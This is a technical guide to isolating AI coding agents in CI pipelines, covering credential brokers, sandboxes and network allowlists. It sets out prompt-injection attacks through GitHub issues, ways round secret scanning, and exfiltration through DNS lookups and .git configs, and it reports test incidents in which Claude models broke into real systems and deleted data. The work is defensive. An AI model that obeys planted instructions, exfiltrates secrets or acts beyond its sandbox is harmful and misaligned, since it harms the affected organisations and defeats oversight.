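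Google disabled the workflow in several repositories. On 24 April 2026, eight days after the first report, it published corrected versions of Gemini CLI and of the action that runs it in pipelines. The agent had been running in a mode that approved every tool call and ignored the list of permitted tools, and the new versions enforce the list. An agent permitted to use any tool that reads files could still find a saved token, so Lisichkin recommends configuring the download step not to save it.

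### Comment and Control

In April 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan reported the same weakness in agents from three companies. *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) describes demonstrations, some with researchers from Johns Hopkins University, in which text in GitHub issues and pull requests led agents to publish credentials from their runners. The attack is called "Comment and Control" because the attacker uses GitHub both to send instructions and to collect the results.

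| Agent | Credentials it exposed | What failed | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | Key for Anthropic's models, job token | The agent could run any command and inherited every environment variable | Blocked one command and added warnings to the documentation |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | Key for Gemini | The agent could reach the key and post public comments | Added instructions to the system prompt |
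| GitHub's Copilot coding agent | Four GitHub and Copilot credentials | GitHub removed secrets from one process but left them in others on the same runner | Called it a known limitation and said it was exploring restrictions |

GitHub had put the most effort into preventing this. Its stated principle is not to pass pipeline secrets to agents automatically, and its Copilot agent had three protections. The first removed sensitive variables from the process that runs the agent's commands, but that process could read the variables of neighbouring processes. The second scanned the agent's changes for text that looks like a credential, but missed encoded credentials. The third was a firewall, which allowed traffic to GitHub because the agent has to deliver its work there. The attack also needed a person to assign the issue to Copilot, but GitHub does not display the part of the issue that contained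 the instructions.

Anthropic rated its case critical (9.4 out of 10) and said it had not designed the action to withstand prompt injection. Guan objects that blocking one command achieves little, since other commands produce the same information, and recommends listing the few tools an agent may use. This reasoning is sound, although Guan didn't attempt a full bypass of Anthropic's fix. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* adds Guan's later remark that Google's new instructions leave the agent's tools unchanged. All three companies paid rewards but published no security advisories for these findings, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, so users of older versions may not have known to update.

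Some repositories with agents are not exposed, because GitHub by default withholds secrets from workflows started by pull requests from forks. *Copilot or Coconspirator* describes similar treatment for Dependabot, GitHub's program for updating software libraries, whose pull requests start workflows with a read-only job token and a separate store of secrets. Workflows that start when somebody opens an issue, such as the example organisation's triage workflow, do not get this protection.

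In both reports, someone had removed a credential from the place where the agent was expected to look, but a copy remained elsewhere on the same machine. An engineer has to check the disk, every process on the runner, and any cloud role attached to the machine. The surest approach is never to put the credential on that machine.

### From a public issue to a Google Cloud project

The Gemini CLI repository had a second weakness, involving federation. Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* (August 2026) describes how a public issue could again lead the triage agent to run commands. The runner held a plain-text file of cloud credentials, which an attacker could use to act as the workflow's service account. That account should have had only the few permissions that triage requires.

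The workflow's account had too broad a grant of the Service Account Token Creator role, which lets its holder obtain tokens for other service accounts. The grant covered the whole project, Google Cloud's unit for grouping resources. An attacker could therefore act as any service account in the project, including one with the Editor role, which can change most of the project's resources. A rule in Fugue's *IAM users should not have project-level ‘Service Account User’* advises against granting users this role across a project and recommends granting it on a specific service account instead. Applied to the workflow's account, the rule would have limited the attacker to the service accounts named in its grants.

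Google told the researchers that the project was a sandbox used only for Gemini CLI's triage, so the damage would have been small. It is more worrying that Google's official setup script created the grant, because Google's tutorial on secure authentication, *Use Gemini CLI Security Extension for GitHub PR reviews*, tells readers to run that script. Organisations that followed the tutorial could have the same grant in projects that contain much more. Google has since fixed the flaw, but correcting a script doesn't withdraw roles it has already granted, so those organisations should check their projects.

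Federation worked as intended and gave a short-lived credential to the right workflow, but an attacker who controlled that workflow could have used the credential before it expired.

### Brokers and proxies

A credential broker or proxy is a separate program that keeps the credential outside the agent's process. The agent sends it a request without the credential, and the program checks the destination, adds the credential and forwards the request. The agent receives only the response. GitHub Agentic Workflows protects the model service's key this way.

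Kenney and colleagues, who all work for Corvic, tested the company's own product of this kind, Corvic Security Vault. Code that an agent runs in this system receives a list of connectors, each representing one outside service. When the code sends a request to a connector's registered address, the vault adds the credential to the request outside the code's process.

On 27 September 2026 they ran two experiments from inside the sandbox, with 16 probes and an expected result for each. One experiment used a GitHub connector and the other used a connector for FRED, an economic database. They searched for credentials in the environment variables, in 12 common file locations and in the requests as the code had prepared them. To see whether the vault would attach a credential to a request for the wrong address, they contacted three services that send back whatever they receive. They also called OpenAI's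 service without a connector for it.

All 16 probes gave the expected result. GitHub recognised the user although the code held no credential, the three services received no credential, and OpenAI refused the call because it lacked one. The FRED connector did not work because the vault was set up to send the key in a header (a labelled field that accompanies a request), while FRED takes it in the web address. Kenney and colleagues counted this as a functional failure, not a security failure, since nothing leaked.

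That failure weakens the FRED experiment more than they acknowledge. The experiment does not show that the vault attached the key at all, and a key that is never attached cannot leak. Only the GitHub experiment both used a working credential and searched for it without finding it. They acknowledge that 16 probes are too few to estimate how often leaks occur, and they did not test redirects or a registered service that turns hostile. Since the company was testing its own product, the result is best read as a check that this product does not leak in the most obvious places. The general claim needs less evidence, because an agent cannot read a secret that never enters its machine.

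### Why misuse remains possible

An agent that cannot copy a credential can still use it. If the vault holds a GitHub token that can delete repositories, a hijacked agent can send a deletion request and the vault will authenticate it. Kenney and colleagues rated eight threats by likelihood and impact, with a maximum score of 25. The vault lowered their score for secrets that users paste into a prompt from 25 to 4, but their score for a connector with excessive permissions only from 20 to 15. These scores are opinions, not measurements, but the smaller reduction for connectors makes sense because moving a token into a vault doesn't change its permissions.

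Preventing token theft still helps, because a thief can use a copied token from anywhere until it expires, without going through the organisation's proxy. An attacker who can only send requests through the proxy has access only while the agent runs, and the organisation can record or refuse every request.

The proxy becomes much more useful when it also checks what each request does. For the login fix, it could permit only downloads from the one private library. GitHub's older interface generally uses different request methods for reading and changing data, but its newer one, GraphQL, accepts both through the same method and address. A rule based only on the method and address can't distinguish them, so the proxy must inspect the contents of each GraphQL request or block that interface. In Google's August case, a simple proxy would have kept the credential file off the runner, but the agent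 could still have asked the proxy for another service account's token unless a rule prohibited such requests.

A proxy that holds every credential is also an attractive target, and it can become a confused deputy. If it adds the library's token to any request that reaches it, the triage agent can read the library through the connector meant for the login job. The proxy has to identify the calling job before it selects a credential. Giving each job a separate proxy with only that job's credentials makes this simpler, but it means running more proxies.

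### Temporary elevation

When a job needs more access than its normal role provides, an organisation can grant the extra access for a short time, which engineers call just-in-time elevation. AWS places elevation with automatic revocation at the fourth of its five maturity levels and reserves it for operations that need high privileges.

The person who grants access should be responsible for the resource and should not rely on the agent's account of why it needs access. For the login fix, that person is the library's maintainer, who should see the operation, the repository, the duration and the issue that started the job, all taken from the system's records. A reasonable grant would be read access to that one library, for one job, for up to 30 minutes. If the fix requires restarting a production service, the elevated role should go to the small program that performs restarts and should cover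 only the service that the on-call engineer named.

Approvers make mistakes, so there should be a limit on what they can grant. AWS calls this a permissions boundary. A role can use a permission only if both its own policy and the boundary allow it. If the boundary for agent roles leaves out deleting databases, those roles cannot delete them, even if a hurried approver grants the permission.

AWS also warns against widening an agent's permissions whenever it reports an access-denied error. The agent may have a legitimate new need, or it may be following instructions in a hostile issue to look for something outside its task. Someone should find out which before granting more access.

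The extra access should end when the job finishes or the time runs out, whichever comes first, and the agent's context should end with it. On AWS, ending access early takes two steps, because removing a job's right to assume a role does not cancel temporary credentials the job already has. An administrator must also add a rule that refuses all sessions begun before a certain time, and should practise this before an emergency.

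## Isolating the place where the agent runs code

A hijacked agent can run any program on the runner, even if the runner holds no credentials. To fix the login page, the agent has to run the product's tests, and a test can open files, start other programs and connect to other computers. A sandbox limits these actions from outside the program. Anthropic argues that the sandbox has to restrict both file access and network access. An agent with open network access can send out any SSH key (a login key for other machines) it finds on disk, and an agent with open file access can easily escape the sandbox and reach the network.

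### What an attacker has to defeat

To open a file or a connection, a program must make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Most sandboxes differ in how they filter these calls and in which kernel receives them.

| Boundary | How it works | What code inside must defeat to get out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox, such as Seatbelt on macOS or bubblewrap on Linux | The computer's own kernel limits which files and connections the program can use | A gap in the rules, or the kernel | Some tools fail |
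| Container | The program has its own files and list of processes but shares the host's kernel | The kernel, the container software or a careless setting | Building an image with every tool the agent needs |
| Container with a user-space kernel, such as Google's gVisor | An ordinary program handles most of the container's system calls | That program, then the host's kernel | Slower file access, and some unsupported system calls |
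| Small virtual machine, such as Amazon's Firecracker | The program has its own kernel on virtual hardware | Usually that kernel, then the software that runs the virtual machine | A whole system image to maintain |
| Separate cloud account | The cloud provider refuses requests from other accounts by default | A role, key or network link that connects the accounts | More accounts to administer |

Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* compares most of these options for Claude Code. It describes a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation, but rates the setup effort as high, compared with minimal for the built-in sandbox on a Mac. Start-up time is now a fairly weak reason to avoid virtual machines. Amazon designed Firecracker to start running a customer's code in about 125 milliseconds, with less than 5 MB of extra memory per machine. How much gVisor slows a program depends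 more on the work. It hardly slows a long calculation, but it might slow a build that opens thousands of small files.

The lighter sandboxes have compatibility problems too. On recent versions of Ubuntu, the default security settings block bubblewrap until an administrator adds an exception. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns that the Linux sandbox of Codex, its coding agent, may not work inside a Docker container, and suggests turning the sandbox off in that case and relying on the container. A malicious project can then send anything in the container, including Codex's credentials, to any destination the network rules allow.

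Unlike the other four options, a separate cloud account limits what code can reach through a cloud role. A virtual machine, for example, does not stop code inside it from using a role. Code in a separate account can still read the disk of the machine it runs on. In the example organisation, staging and production share an account, so one carelessly written role can reach both. If the agent's tests ran in a third account that contained nothing else and that no role in the main account trusted, an attacker who took over the third account could waste money but not touch the product.

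GitHub's runner is already a fresh virtual machine, so the example organisation has a strong boundary between its jobs and everyone else's. But it has no strong boundary inside the runner between the agent and the steps that handle tokens. Running the agent in a container on that machine would add one.

### What to share, hide and destroy

Code in the sandbox can use whatever the engineer puts there, however strong the boundary is. The engineer can mount a folder from the host, which makes it available inside the sandbox. The mount can be writable or read-only.

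| Item | What the agent should get | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | A writable copy of the repository it is fixing | Its edits stay in the copy until somebody accepts them |
| Home directory | An empty one | The real one often contains SSH keys, cloud credentials and saved logins |
| Configuration files | Read-only copies | Programs outside the sandbox may act on them later |
| Control sockets | None | Anyone who can send commands to Docker's socket can usually start a container that has the host's whole disk |
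| Package caches | A private or read-only copy | The next job may run a package that this one altered |
| Files from earlier runs | None | An attacker may have left programs or instructions in them |

Configuration files need the most care because many people think of them as data. Git, which tracks changes to code, keeps its settings in a hidden folder called .git, and some of those settings name programs for Git to run. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports eight flaws that let such settings, in a repository received from elsewhere, run commands through seven coding agents. Four of the flaws had no patch when the article appeared.

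An attack can also escape the sandbox without exploiting the kernel if a program outside the sandbox reads files the agent wrote inside it. *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes this risk. For example, if the agent can edit Git's settings, the developer's next Git command may run the attacker's program with the developer's full access.

Codex makes .git and its own settings folders read-only, even inside a folder that the agent can otherwise change. When Claude Code's sandbox is on, it blocks writes to the agent's settings, the shell's start-up files, the settings of common code editors and the parts of .git that can run programs. Anthropic also offers the sandbox software as a separate package, the sandbox runtime, which can enclose the whole agent. On Linux, that package lists the files to protect only once, at launch, so it does not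 cover a repository that the agent downloads later. Anthropic advises that, after an unattended run, users review anything the session created. The example organisation can avoid most of that review by taking only a patch out of the sandbox and destroying everything else. A fixed check can send any patch that changes workflows or settings to a person.

Control sockets are easy to overlook. On Windows, developers can run Claude Code in a Linux environment, which starts Windows programs by sending requests to Windows through a socket. Anthropic says that users must install an optional filter to block this socket. Without the filter, a sandboxed command could start a Windows program that runs outside the sandbox.

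### The cost of hiding too much

GitHub found that many coding agents rely on access to the whole machine and break in a plain container. For these agents, GitHub Agentic Workflows has a more permissive mode that shares part of the runner's file system. It mounts selected system directories read-only, so the agent can use the installed copies of Python, Node.js or Go but cannot alter them. It then starts the agent in a chroot, where those directories look like the entire disk. The home and temporary directories stay writable.

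Sharing the host's disk with the sandbox saves the engineer from building an image with every tool in it, but programs tend to leave credentials in the home directory. The usual solution is to mount an empty folder over each sensitive path, which hides the credentials from code in the sandbox while tools elsewhere on the disk keep working.

This works only if somebody knows every sensitive path. Google's engineers overlooked one when they left Gemini CLI's job token in the repository's settings file. It is safer to start from an empty home directory and add files as tools turn out to need them, for the same reason that Saltzer and Schroeder preferred to start from no access. Some jobs will fail at first, and the engineer will have to find out which file each one was missing.

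### Separate containers for tools

An agent's tools are also programs, often written by people outside the organisation. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Anthropic says local MCP servers run outside the sandbox with the developer's full access. A flaw in a server that fetches error logs could therefore expose every file the developer can open.

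*Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes an open-source platform that gives each tool its own container. It runs on Kubernetes, a system for managing containers. When a user sends an agent a message, the platform starts a pod, a group of containers that share a network address. The agent runs in one container, and each MCP server runs in its own, with separate files and processes. The platform passes a secret only to the container that needs it, normally the MCP server's.

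In the example, the log tool's container would hold the credentials for the staging logs. The agent would ask the tool for recent errors from the login service and get text back. Code in the agent's container could search every file and process there without finding the credentials. GitHub's Copilot agent lacked this separation, so its commands could read secrets from neighbouring processes on the same runner.

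The containers in a pod still share the loopback interface, the internal connection that programs on one machine use to communicate. A compromised MCP server could send requests to the other servers in its pod, and any server that did not check who was calling would use its credentials on the attacker's behalf. GitHub warns of a similar weakness in its proxy, which keeps the model service's key away from the agent but cannot be relied on to distinguish the agent from other code in the agent's container.

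Benkovich and Valkov, who work on the Agyn platform, write that even a compromised model "cannot leak credentials or access unauthorised services". The claim about credentials is plausible for a secret that never enters the agent's container, provided that the tool never returns the secret in its output. The claim about services depends on whether each organisation writes its access policies correctly. The paper supports its claims with a table comparing the features of five platforms, and reports no attempts to attack Agyn. It leaves the choice between ordinary containers and stronger isolation to whoever configures the machines.

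Contrary to the advice above, Agyn keeps an agent's disk between sessions. It stops the agent's pod after five idle minutes by default and deletes the pod's network identity, then reattaches the disk when the user sends another message. This is useful in a conversation that lasts for days, but it also means that a hostile file remains when the agent resumes. The file is present only for the same user and task, because every task gets its own instance. A triage job does not need to be resumed, so the example organisation should delete the disk.

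GitHub Agentic Workflows also runs custom MCP servers in separate containers and lets the workflow's author list the operations each server may offer. For example, the author could allow GitHub's own server to read issues but not delete repositories.

### Why a list of permitted commands is not isolation

Many coding agents keep a list of commands that they may run without asking the user. Such a list reduces interruptions and catches some honest mistakes, but commands are checked against it only by their text, before they run, and it is hard to tell from the text what a program will do. The operating system applies a sandbox's limits to the program while it runs. Anthropic notes that these limits hold "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests".

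An allowed command can do more than its name suggests because its behaviour depends on files and settings that the agent controls. For example, the standard command for running a JavaScript project's tests runs whatever a project file specifies, so an agent that can edit the file can make the approved command do almost anything. Settings placed in front of a command can also change which program runs, so Claude Code does not automatically approve commands with such settings, even inside its sandbox.

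Exceptions to a sandbox have the same problem. Claude Code lets users name commands to run outside the sandbox when a tool doesn't work inside it. Anthropic warns against exempting a tool that reads its commands from a file in the project, because the agent can write the file and then run the tool with the user's full access. Guan objected after the "Comment and Control" report that a list of forbidden commands is no better.

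*Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Novee presented related critical flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at the Black Hat conference in August. A single untrusted GitHub issue was enough to compromise an automated workflow. According to *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026), Novee's Elad Meged used the flaws to steal pipeline secrets from the three companies' own repositories, where the agents ran in their default configurations.

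Witts calls the common cause a failure in handing over trust. The agent's code accepts something as safe at one stage, and a later stage uses it with more authority than the first check was designed for. A command filter is prone to this because it approves text that another program then interprets by its own rules. The demonstrations are unusually good evidence because Meged attacked Google's real workflows, whereas Pillar Security had tested copies with loosened instructions. If the companies' own repositories were exposed, many of their customers' probably were too. The companies have released mitigations, but the next agent may well contain another check that fails in this way. If the pipeline's secrets are on a different machine, an attacker who gets past the check finds no secrets to steal.

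### A cloud role inside AWS's sandbox

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is AWS's service for building and running agents. Its Code Interpreter runs code in a Firecracker virtual machine. Customers can attach an execution role to let that code use AWS. The machine then has a metadata service, an internal address that provides the role's temporary credentials. BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* points out that any code in the machine can collect them.

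In September 2026, researchers at BeyondTrust, which sells access-management software, described how an outsider might get code into the machine (Smith, 2026, *A Package Name Was All It Took to Reach an AI Agent's AWS Credentials*). AgentCore's Python library has a function that installs extra software packages in the sandbox. The function inserted each package's name into a shell command, so anyone who could choose the name could add their own commands. If the interpreter had a role, those commands could fetch the role's credentials and use all its permissions.

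AWS needed two attempts to fix this, and both flaws were in string checks. The first check looked for five forbidden characters, a list that AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026) describes as incomplete. In April AWS replaced it with a pattern for valid names. Sergio Garcia, the BeyondTrust researcher who had reported the problem, found that the pattern was also too permissive. Version 1.18.1 of the library, released in July, narrows the pattern and also quotes each name, so the shell treats it as text whatever it contains. Each flaw scored 7.3 out of 10 for severity on the older of two common scales. AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) tells customers to upgrade. Those who cannot should not pass untrusted or model-generated names to the function.

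The attack succeeded without breaking out of the virtual machine because the role's credentials were available inside it and worked on the rest of the customer's account. The patch also matters less than it appears to for agents that write their own code. Code Interpreter is designed to run submitted code, so a hijacked agent can request the credentials directly from the metadata service without exploiting a flaw in the package function.

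The role is the setting that limits the damage. Code Interpreter works without one, and the machine then has no credentials to expose. BeyondTrust recommends creating it without a role unless the code inside needs AWS, and the same applies to AgentCore's browser tool. In the example, the login page's tests do not use AWS, so their sandbox needs no role. If some tests did use AWS, the role should cover only the operations those tests call.

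AgentCore's other two environments, Runtime and Harness, run the agents themselves and need a role. BeyondTrust found that if one of these environments accepts AWS's own form of sign-in, a single AWS permission lets its holder run commands there as the administrator, bypassing the agent, the model and any guardrails. AWS's ready-made full-access policy for AgentCore includes that permission, so an employee with the policy may be able to use roles that nobody meant to give them. An inventory of an agent's access should therefore also record who can run commands on its machine.

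### What the main coding agents do by default

Anthropic and OpenAI have chosen different defaults for agents on a developer's own computer.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off until the user turns it on | On |
| What the sandbox covers | Shell commands and the programs they start | Commands that the model generates |
| Writing | The working directory and a temporary directory | The current workspace, which includes temporary directories |
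| Reading | Nearly the whole computer, including credential files | Files, except those that the user's settings make unreadable |
| Network | No sites allowed at first, and normally a request for approval at each new one | Off |
| Windows without a Linux environment | No sandbox | A separate Windows sandbox |

The rows after the first describe Claude Code after someone turns on its sandbox. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a package is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it, unless the failIfUnavailable setting is on, which makes the program exit instead. Claude may also retry a blocked command outside the sandbox, though in most modes a person or a second model must approve first. Users can turn these retries off, but before version 2.1.285 a project's settings file could turn them back on, so a repository's author could weaken the sandbox of anyone who opened the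 repository.

Codex users can switch off both the sandbox and the approvals with one option, which OpenAI advises against. OpenAI's administrators restrict its own staff to two modes, one that reads files and one that also writes to the workspace. Users of Codex or Claude Code who keep credentials on their computer should explicitly block access to them, because Anthropic says that Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to protect, and in Codex the user's profile has to name the files that commands must not read.

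Both companies also run agents on their own machines. Each of Anthropic's cloud sessions gets a virtual machine, and a proxy outside it holds the user's GitHub token. Codex's cloud version runs in a container. A setup phase first installs the software the project needs, with access to the network and any secrets the user has configured. The service then removes the secrets and, by default, disconnects the network before the agent starts.

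The example organisation can copy that order on its GitHub runner, but only if the setup commands come from code a maintainer has already accepted. Commands from a stranger's pull request would run while the secrets were still there.

Neither company's local sandbox is enough on its own for triage, where nobody watches the agent work. Anthropic says its built-in sandbox is insufficient for fully unattended runs because file tools and MCP servers stay outside it, and tells users to put the entire agent in a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime. The login fix therefore needs one container for the agent and another for the tests, both with empty home directories and no cloud role, on a runner that GitHub destroys when the job ends.

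## Restricting network access

Even in a fresh container with an empty home directory, the agent can contact any address on the internet unless the engineer restricts its access. Malicious instructions in an issue could lead it to upload the code it has read, download an attacker's program or attack another company's servers. The engineer therefore has to decide which destinations the container can reach.

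### Four levels of access

| Setting | What the agent can contact | Tasks it permits |
|---|---|---|
| No network | Only the language model | Labelling issues, reviewing code, running tests whose libraries are already installed |
| Package mirror only | Also an internal server that holds copies of approved libraries | Fixes that add or update a library |
| Egress allowlist | Also the outside sites on a list, with all others blocked | Work that needs a particular service, such as a supplier's documentation |
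| Open access with logging | Everything | Open-ended research by an agent with no private data or credentials |

An engineer should start with the first setting and move down only when a task needs it. Under "No network", the agent can still reach the model, which normally runs on the provider's computers. GitHub's *Network Configuration Guide* confirms that an empty list still permits this traffic. Product names can also mislead. For example, AWS says the "Sandbox" mode of its Code Interpreter allows access to its S3 storage service. Open access is hard to justify for an agent that reads text from strangers, because a log records an attack but doesn't stop it.

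GitHub suggests finding out which sites a task needs by starting with a short list of allowed sites and adding to it from the log of refused requests. AWS's *Network architecture*, a sample design for coding agents, instead spends one to two weeks logging every request for a site outside the list before blocking any. The agent has nearly open access during that time, so it should work only on old issues that somebody has checked.

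Adding refused sites to the allowlist automatically is unsafe because a hijacked agent's requests also appear in the log. Reports of refused requests can also leak data. GitHub's *Customizing or disabling the firewall for Copilot coding agent* explains that Copilot's pull requests display each blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. In a public repository, an agent could disclose a password by including it in an address that the firewall blocks.

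### One request through GitHub's firewall

GitHub Agentic Workflows enforces its allowlist with a program called the Agent Workflow Firewall. Suppose the agent requests a page from api.github.com, which is on the list. GitHub describes these steps:

1. Before the agent starts, the firewall creates a private network on the runner with one container for the agent and another for Squid, an open-source proxy. Only Squid may open connections to the internet.
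2. The agent opens an encrypted connection to api.github.com. Rules in its container replace the destination with Squid's address, even if the agent has told its programs not to use a proxy.
3. Squid reads the site's name from the start of the connection, which is not encrypted. It does not decrypt the rest.
4. Squid checks the name against a list of blocked sites and then against the allowlist. It refuses any site that is on neither list.
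5. Because api.github.com is on the allowlist, Squid connects to it and passes the encrypted data in both directions.
6. Squid logs the time, the sender and the destination. It also logs requests that it refuses.

The runner has a second set of rules outside both containers. These rules drop any traffic from the private network that bypasses Squid, except name lookups. They also cover any additional containers on that network and block other kinds of connection, such as SSH.

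If Squid crashes, the agent loses its connection. AWS's sample design instead lets name lookups through when its filter fails, so that a brief fault does not end sessions that can last eight hours. A triage job can run again, so its firewall should block all traffic when it fails.

### Why the agent must not control the rules

The firewall needs a Linux permission to change network settings so that it can set up the redirection in step 2, and it gives up that permission before it starts the agent. If the agent had the permission, an attacker could use a hostile issue to tell it to delete the redirection, leaving only the runner's outer rules. Anyone with full administrator rights on the runner can delete those too. GitHub accepts this risk because such an attacker could already read the job's secrets, and because the runner lasts for only one job. The agent must therefore not have administrator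 rights or access to Docker's control socket, which could give it the same rights.

An agent could also change the rules for its next run by editing the workflow file that contains the allowlist, so a person should approve every change to that file. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list outbound network traffic among the actions that may need human approval. Approving changes to the allowlist is more practical than approving each connection, since one test run can make hundreds of connections. In the cloud account, the agent's role must not be able to edit firewall rules or create a new network that lacks those rules.

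### What a domain allowlist misses

An allowlist checks only where a request is going, and many permitted sites accept uploads. Python projects usually need PyPI, the public registry of Python software, which accepts new packages at upload.pypi.org. GitHub's *Network Permissions* explains that an entry for a site also covers all its subdomains, so an entry for pypi.org would let a hijacked agent publish private code as a package, using an account that the attacker supplies. The engineer can put upload.pypi.org on the blocked list, which overrides the allowlist. That doesn't work for npm, the equivalent registry for JavaScript, because it uses the same address for uploads and downloads.

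A stricter proxy can also check whether each request's method is for fetching or sending data. A fetch request can still carry stolen data in its address, so the proxy should also limit the path, for example to one repository. For cloud storage, the most important check is which account owns the storage, because an attacker can rent storage from Amazon under the same amazonaws.com domain that the organisation uses. AWS's *Prevent data exfiltration* provides a policy for the organisation's private connection to AWS that refuses requests to storage outside the organisation. For packages, a read-only mirror is simpler because it accepts no uploads. These limits don't cover comments that the agent is allowed to post on GitHub, which need the earlier rule on readers and channels.

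Name lookups can leak data without any connection to a forbidden site. Before a program contacts a site, it sends the site's name to a name server to get a numeric address. That server may forward the query to one run by the domain's owner, so an attacker who owns a domain can receive data inside a made-up name under that domain. A name can have up to 253 characters, which is enough to hold a password. GitHub's firewall restricts lookups to approved servers, by default Google's, and GitHub presents this as protection against leaks to an attacker's name server. The restriction stops the agent from contacting the attacker's server directly, but Google's server would still forward the query.

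AWS warns of a similar gap in its own cloud, where DNS lookups through the built-in resolver bypass its network firewall. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* reported in March 2026 that researchers had used DNS lookups to get data out of the supposedly restricted Sandbox mode. Gębala, in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, found in April that AWS had tightened this mode, but that the mode for private networks still leaked unless the customer added a DNS filter.

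The filter should resolve only names on the allowlist. In AWS's sample design it costs less than a dollar a month, but it doesn't stop a program from connecting to an IP address it already has. AWS considers this acceptable for a confused agent but not for a sophisticated attacker. A firewall that checks the connections would cost about $274 a month per endpoint. An agent that reads public issues needs such a check because a stranger can put an IP address in an issue. GitHub's proxy already provides one. The container could also do without name lookups if its programs sent each name to the proxy, which would check the name before looking it up.

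Encryption prevents the proxy from checking paths and methods. GitHub's firewall has an optional mode in which the proxy decrypts each request, using a certificate that only the agent's container trusts and that lasts at most a day. The proxy can then read everything, including any credentials. Some programs also refuse to connect because they accept only a site's own certificate. GitHub recommends this mode only for rules that depend on the full address. The mode is much less useful for detecting stolen data because an agent can encrypt a file before sending it.

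The last gap is that a permitted service may contact other sites for its users, as a translation site does when it fetches web pages. *CVE-2026-32947 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes such a case in Harden-Runner, a security tool for GitHub's runners. Google offers domain name lookups over an ordinary web connection. Harden-Runner treated these lookups as harmless traffic to Google, so a program on the runner could use them to send data to an attacker's domain that the tool was supposed to block. Version 2.16.0 fixed the flaw.

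The engineer should leave such services off the list unless they enforce their own list. According to AWS's *Web Search in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds domain and published date filtering* (2026), administrators can now set an allowlist for the search tool at the gateway. The agent can also send lists of sites to include or exclude with each search, but those lists offer no protection once an attacker controls the agent. The runner's firewall cannot restrict a web search that the model's provider runs on its own servers, so the engineer should switch that search off for triage.

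### Limits on internal traffic

The agent also needs limits on which of the organisation's own machines it can reach. The first address to block is the cloud's metadata service, because it provides role credentials. AWS has a safer version that requires a program to get a session token first, and according to Gębala, it became AgentCore's default in February 2026. This version helps against an attacker who can only trick a server into fetching an address, but an attacker who runs code on the machine can get the token too.

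Production databases should be on a network that agents cannot reach, so that agents cannot use a password left in a file to connect. On AWS, security groups (lists of permitted connections) determine which private machines an agent can contact. AWS notes that agents with the same subnets and security groups share network interfaces. A database may therefore be unable to tell them apart by network address. For this reason, an agent that needs staging logs should have its own security group.

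Agents also need protection from one another. In the six agencies' example of a compromised support agent, weak separation lets the attacker move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies recommend putting high-risk agents in separate zones. AWS's sample design does not do this. All its agents share one set of rules, so if 40 repositories each added one site to the allowlist, every agent could reach all 40. GitHub's firewall avoids this by giving each job its own list, but it has no organisation-wide limit, so somebody has to review all the lists.

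### Four tests with an open connection

In September 2026, Anthropic added a fourth incident to the three it had disclosed in July, in which a misconfiguration let Claude models reach real systems from simulations that were supposed to be offline. An outside company, Irregular, built all four exercises. In each, the model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

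| Model | What it reached | Reported damage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company with the same name as the fictional target | The model took credentials and user data, and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | PyPI | A malicious package ran on 15 systems and gave the model access to a security company's infrastructure |
| An internal research model | One company's application, after it had scanned about 9,000 targets | The model broke in, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real |
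| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Systems belonging to third parties | The model broke in after it was unable to abort its task |

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed the open connection. By the July report, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations affected by the first three incidents, and neither had detected the intrusion. The fourth incident happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August because its first search had missed a set of transcripts.

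Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It later judged the models' behaviour misaligned, but still believes that working isolation would have prevented all four incidents. That seems right, since the models used a connection that was already open. An ordinary allowlist might have been less effective. One that included PyPI could have permitted the upload of the malicious package, although it would probably have blocked the free email provider that the model used to register an account.

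Anthropic now asks its partners to run these exercises without internet access by default, allow only a connection to the model, and verify these restrictions before every evaluation. It also tells them to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, because a false claim had given the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

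The example organisation should test its own boundary from inside, because a configuration file shows only what somebody intended. Before the agent starts, a short program should run in the agent's container, with the same user account and network, and try to:

- contact a site that is not on the list, once by name and once by numeric address
- look up a made-up name in a domain that the organisation owns
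- contact the metadata address and a staging database
- contact a permitted site

Only the last attempt should succeed. If it fails too, the network may simply be down, and the other failures aren't evidence that the rules work. Somebody has to check the lookup in the query logs of the domain's own name server, because the query may have left the runner even if the runner reports an error. If any result is wrong, the job should stop. GitHub's *Agentic Workflow Firewall* suggests a simpler test, which is to confirm that a request to example.com fails, but that would miss an open route through name lookups.

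### The example agent's allowlist

An earlier step downloads the public repository, so the agent's container does not need direct access to GitHub. It needs to reach three destinations, all inside the runner or the organisation. Two helper programs, each in its own container, make the outside connections.

| From | To | Reason | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | The model proxy on the runner | The agent cannot work without the model | A hostile issue can run up the bill |
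| Model proxy | The model provider, with the organisation's key only | Somebody else's computers run the model | The provider receives everything the agent reads |
| Agent | The tool gateway on the runner | The agent reads the issue and requests comments, labels and pull requests | The agent can put anything it has read into those requests |
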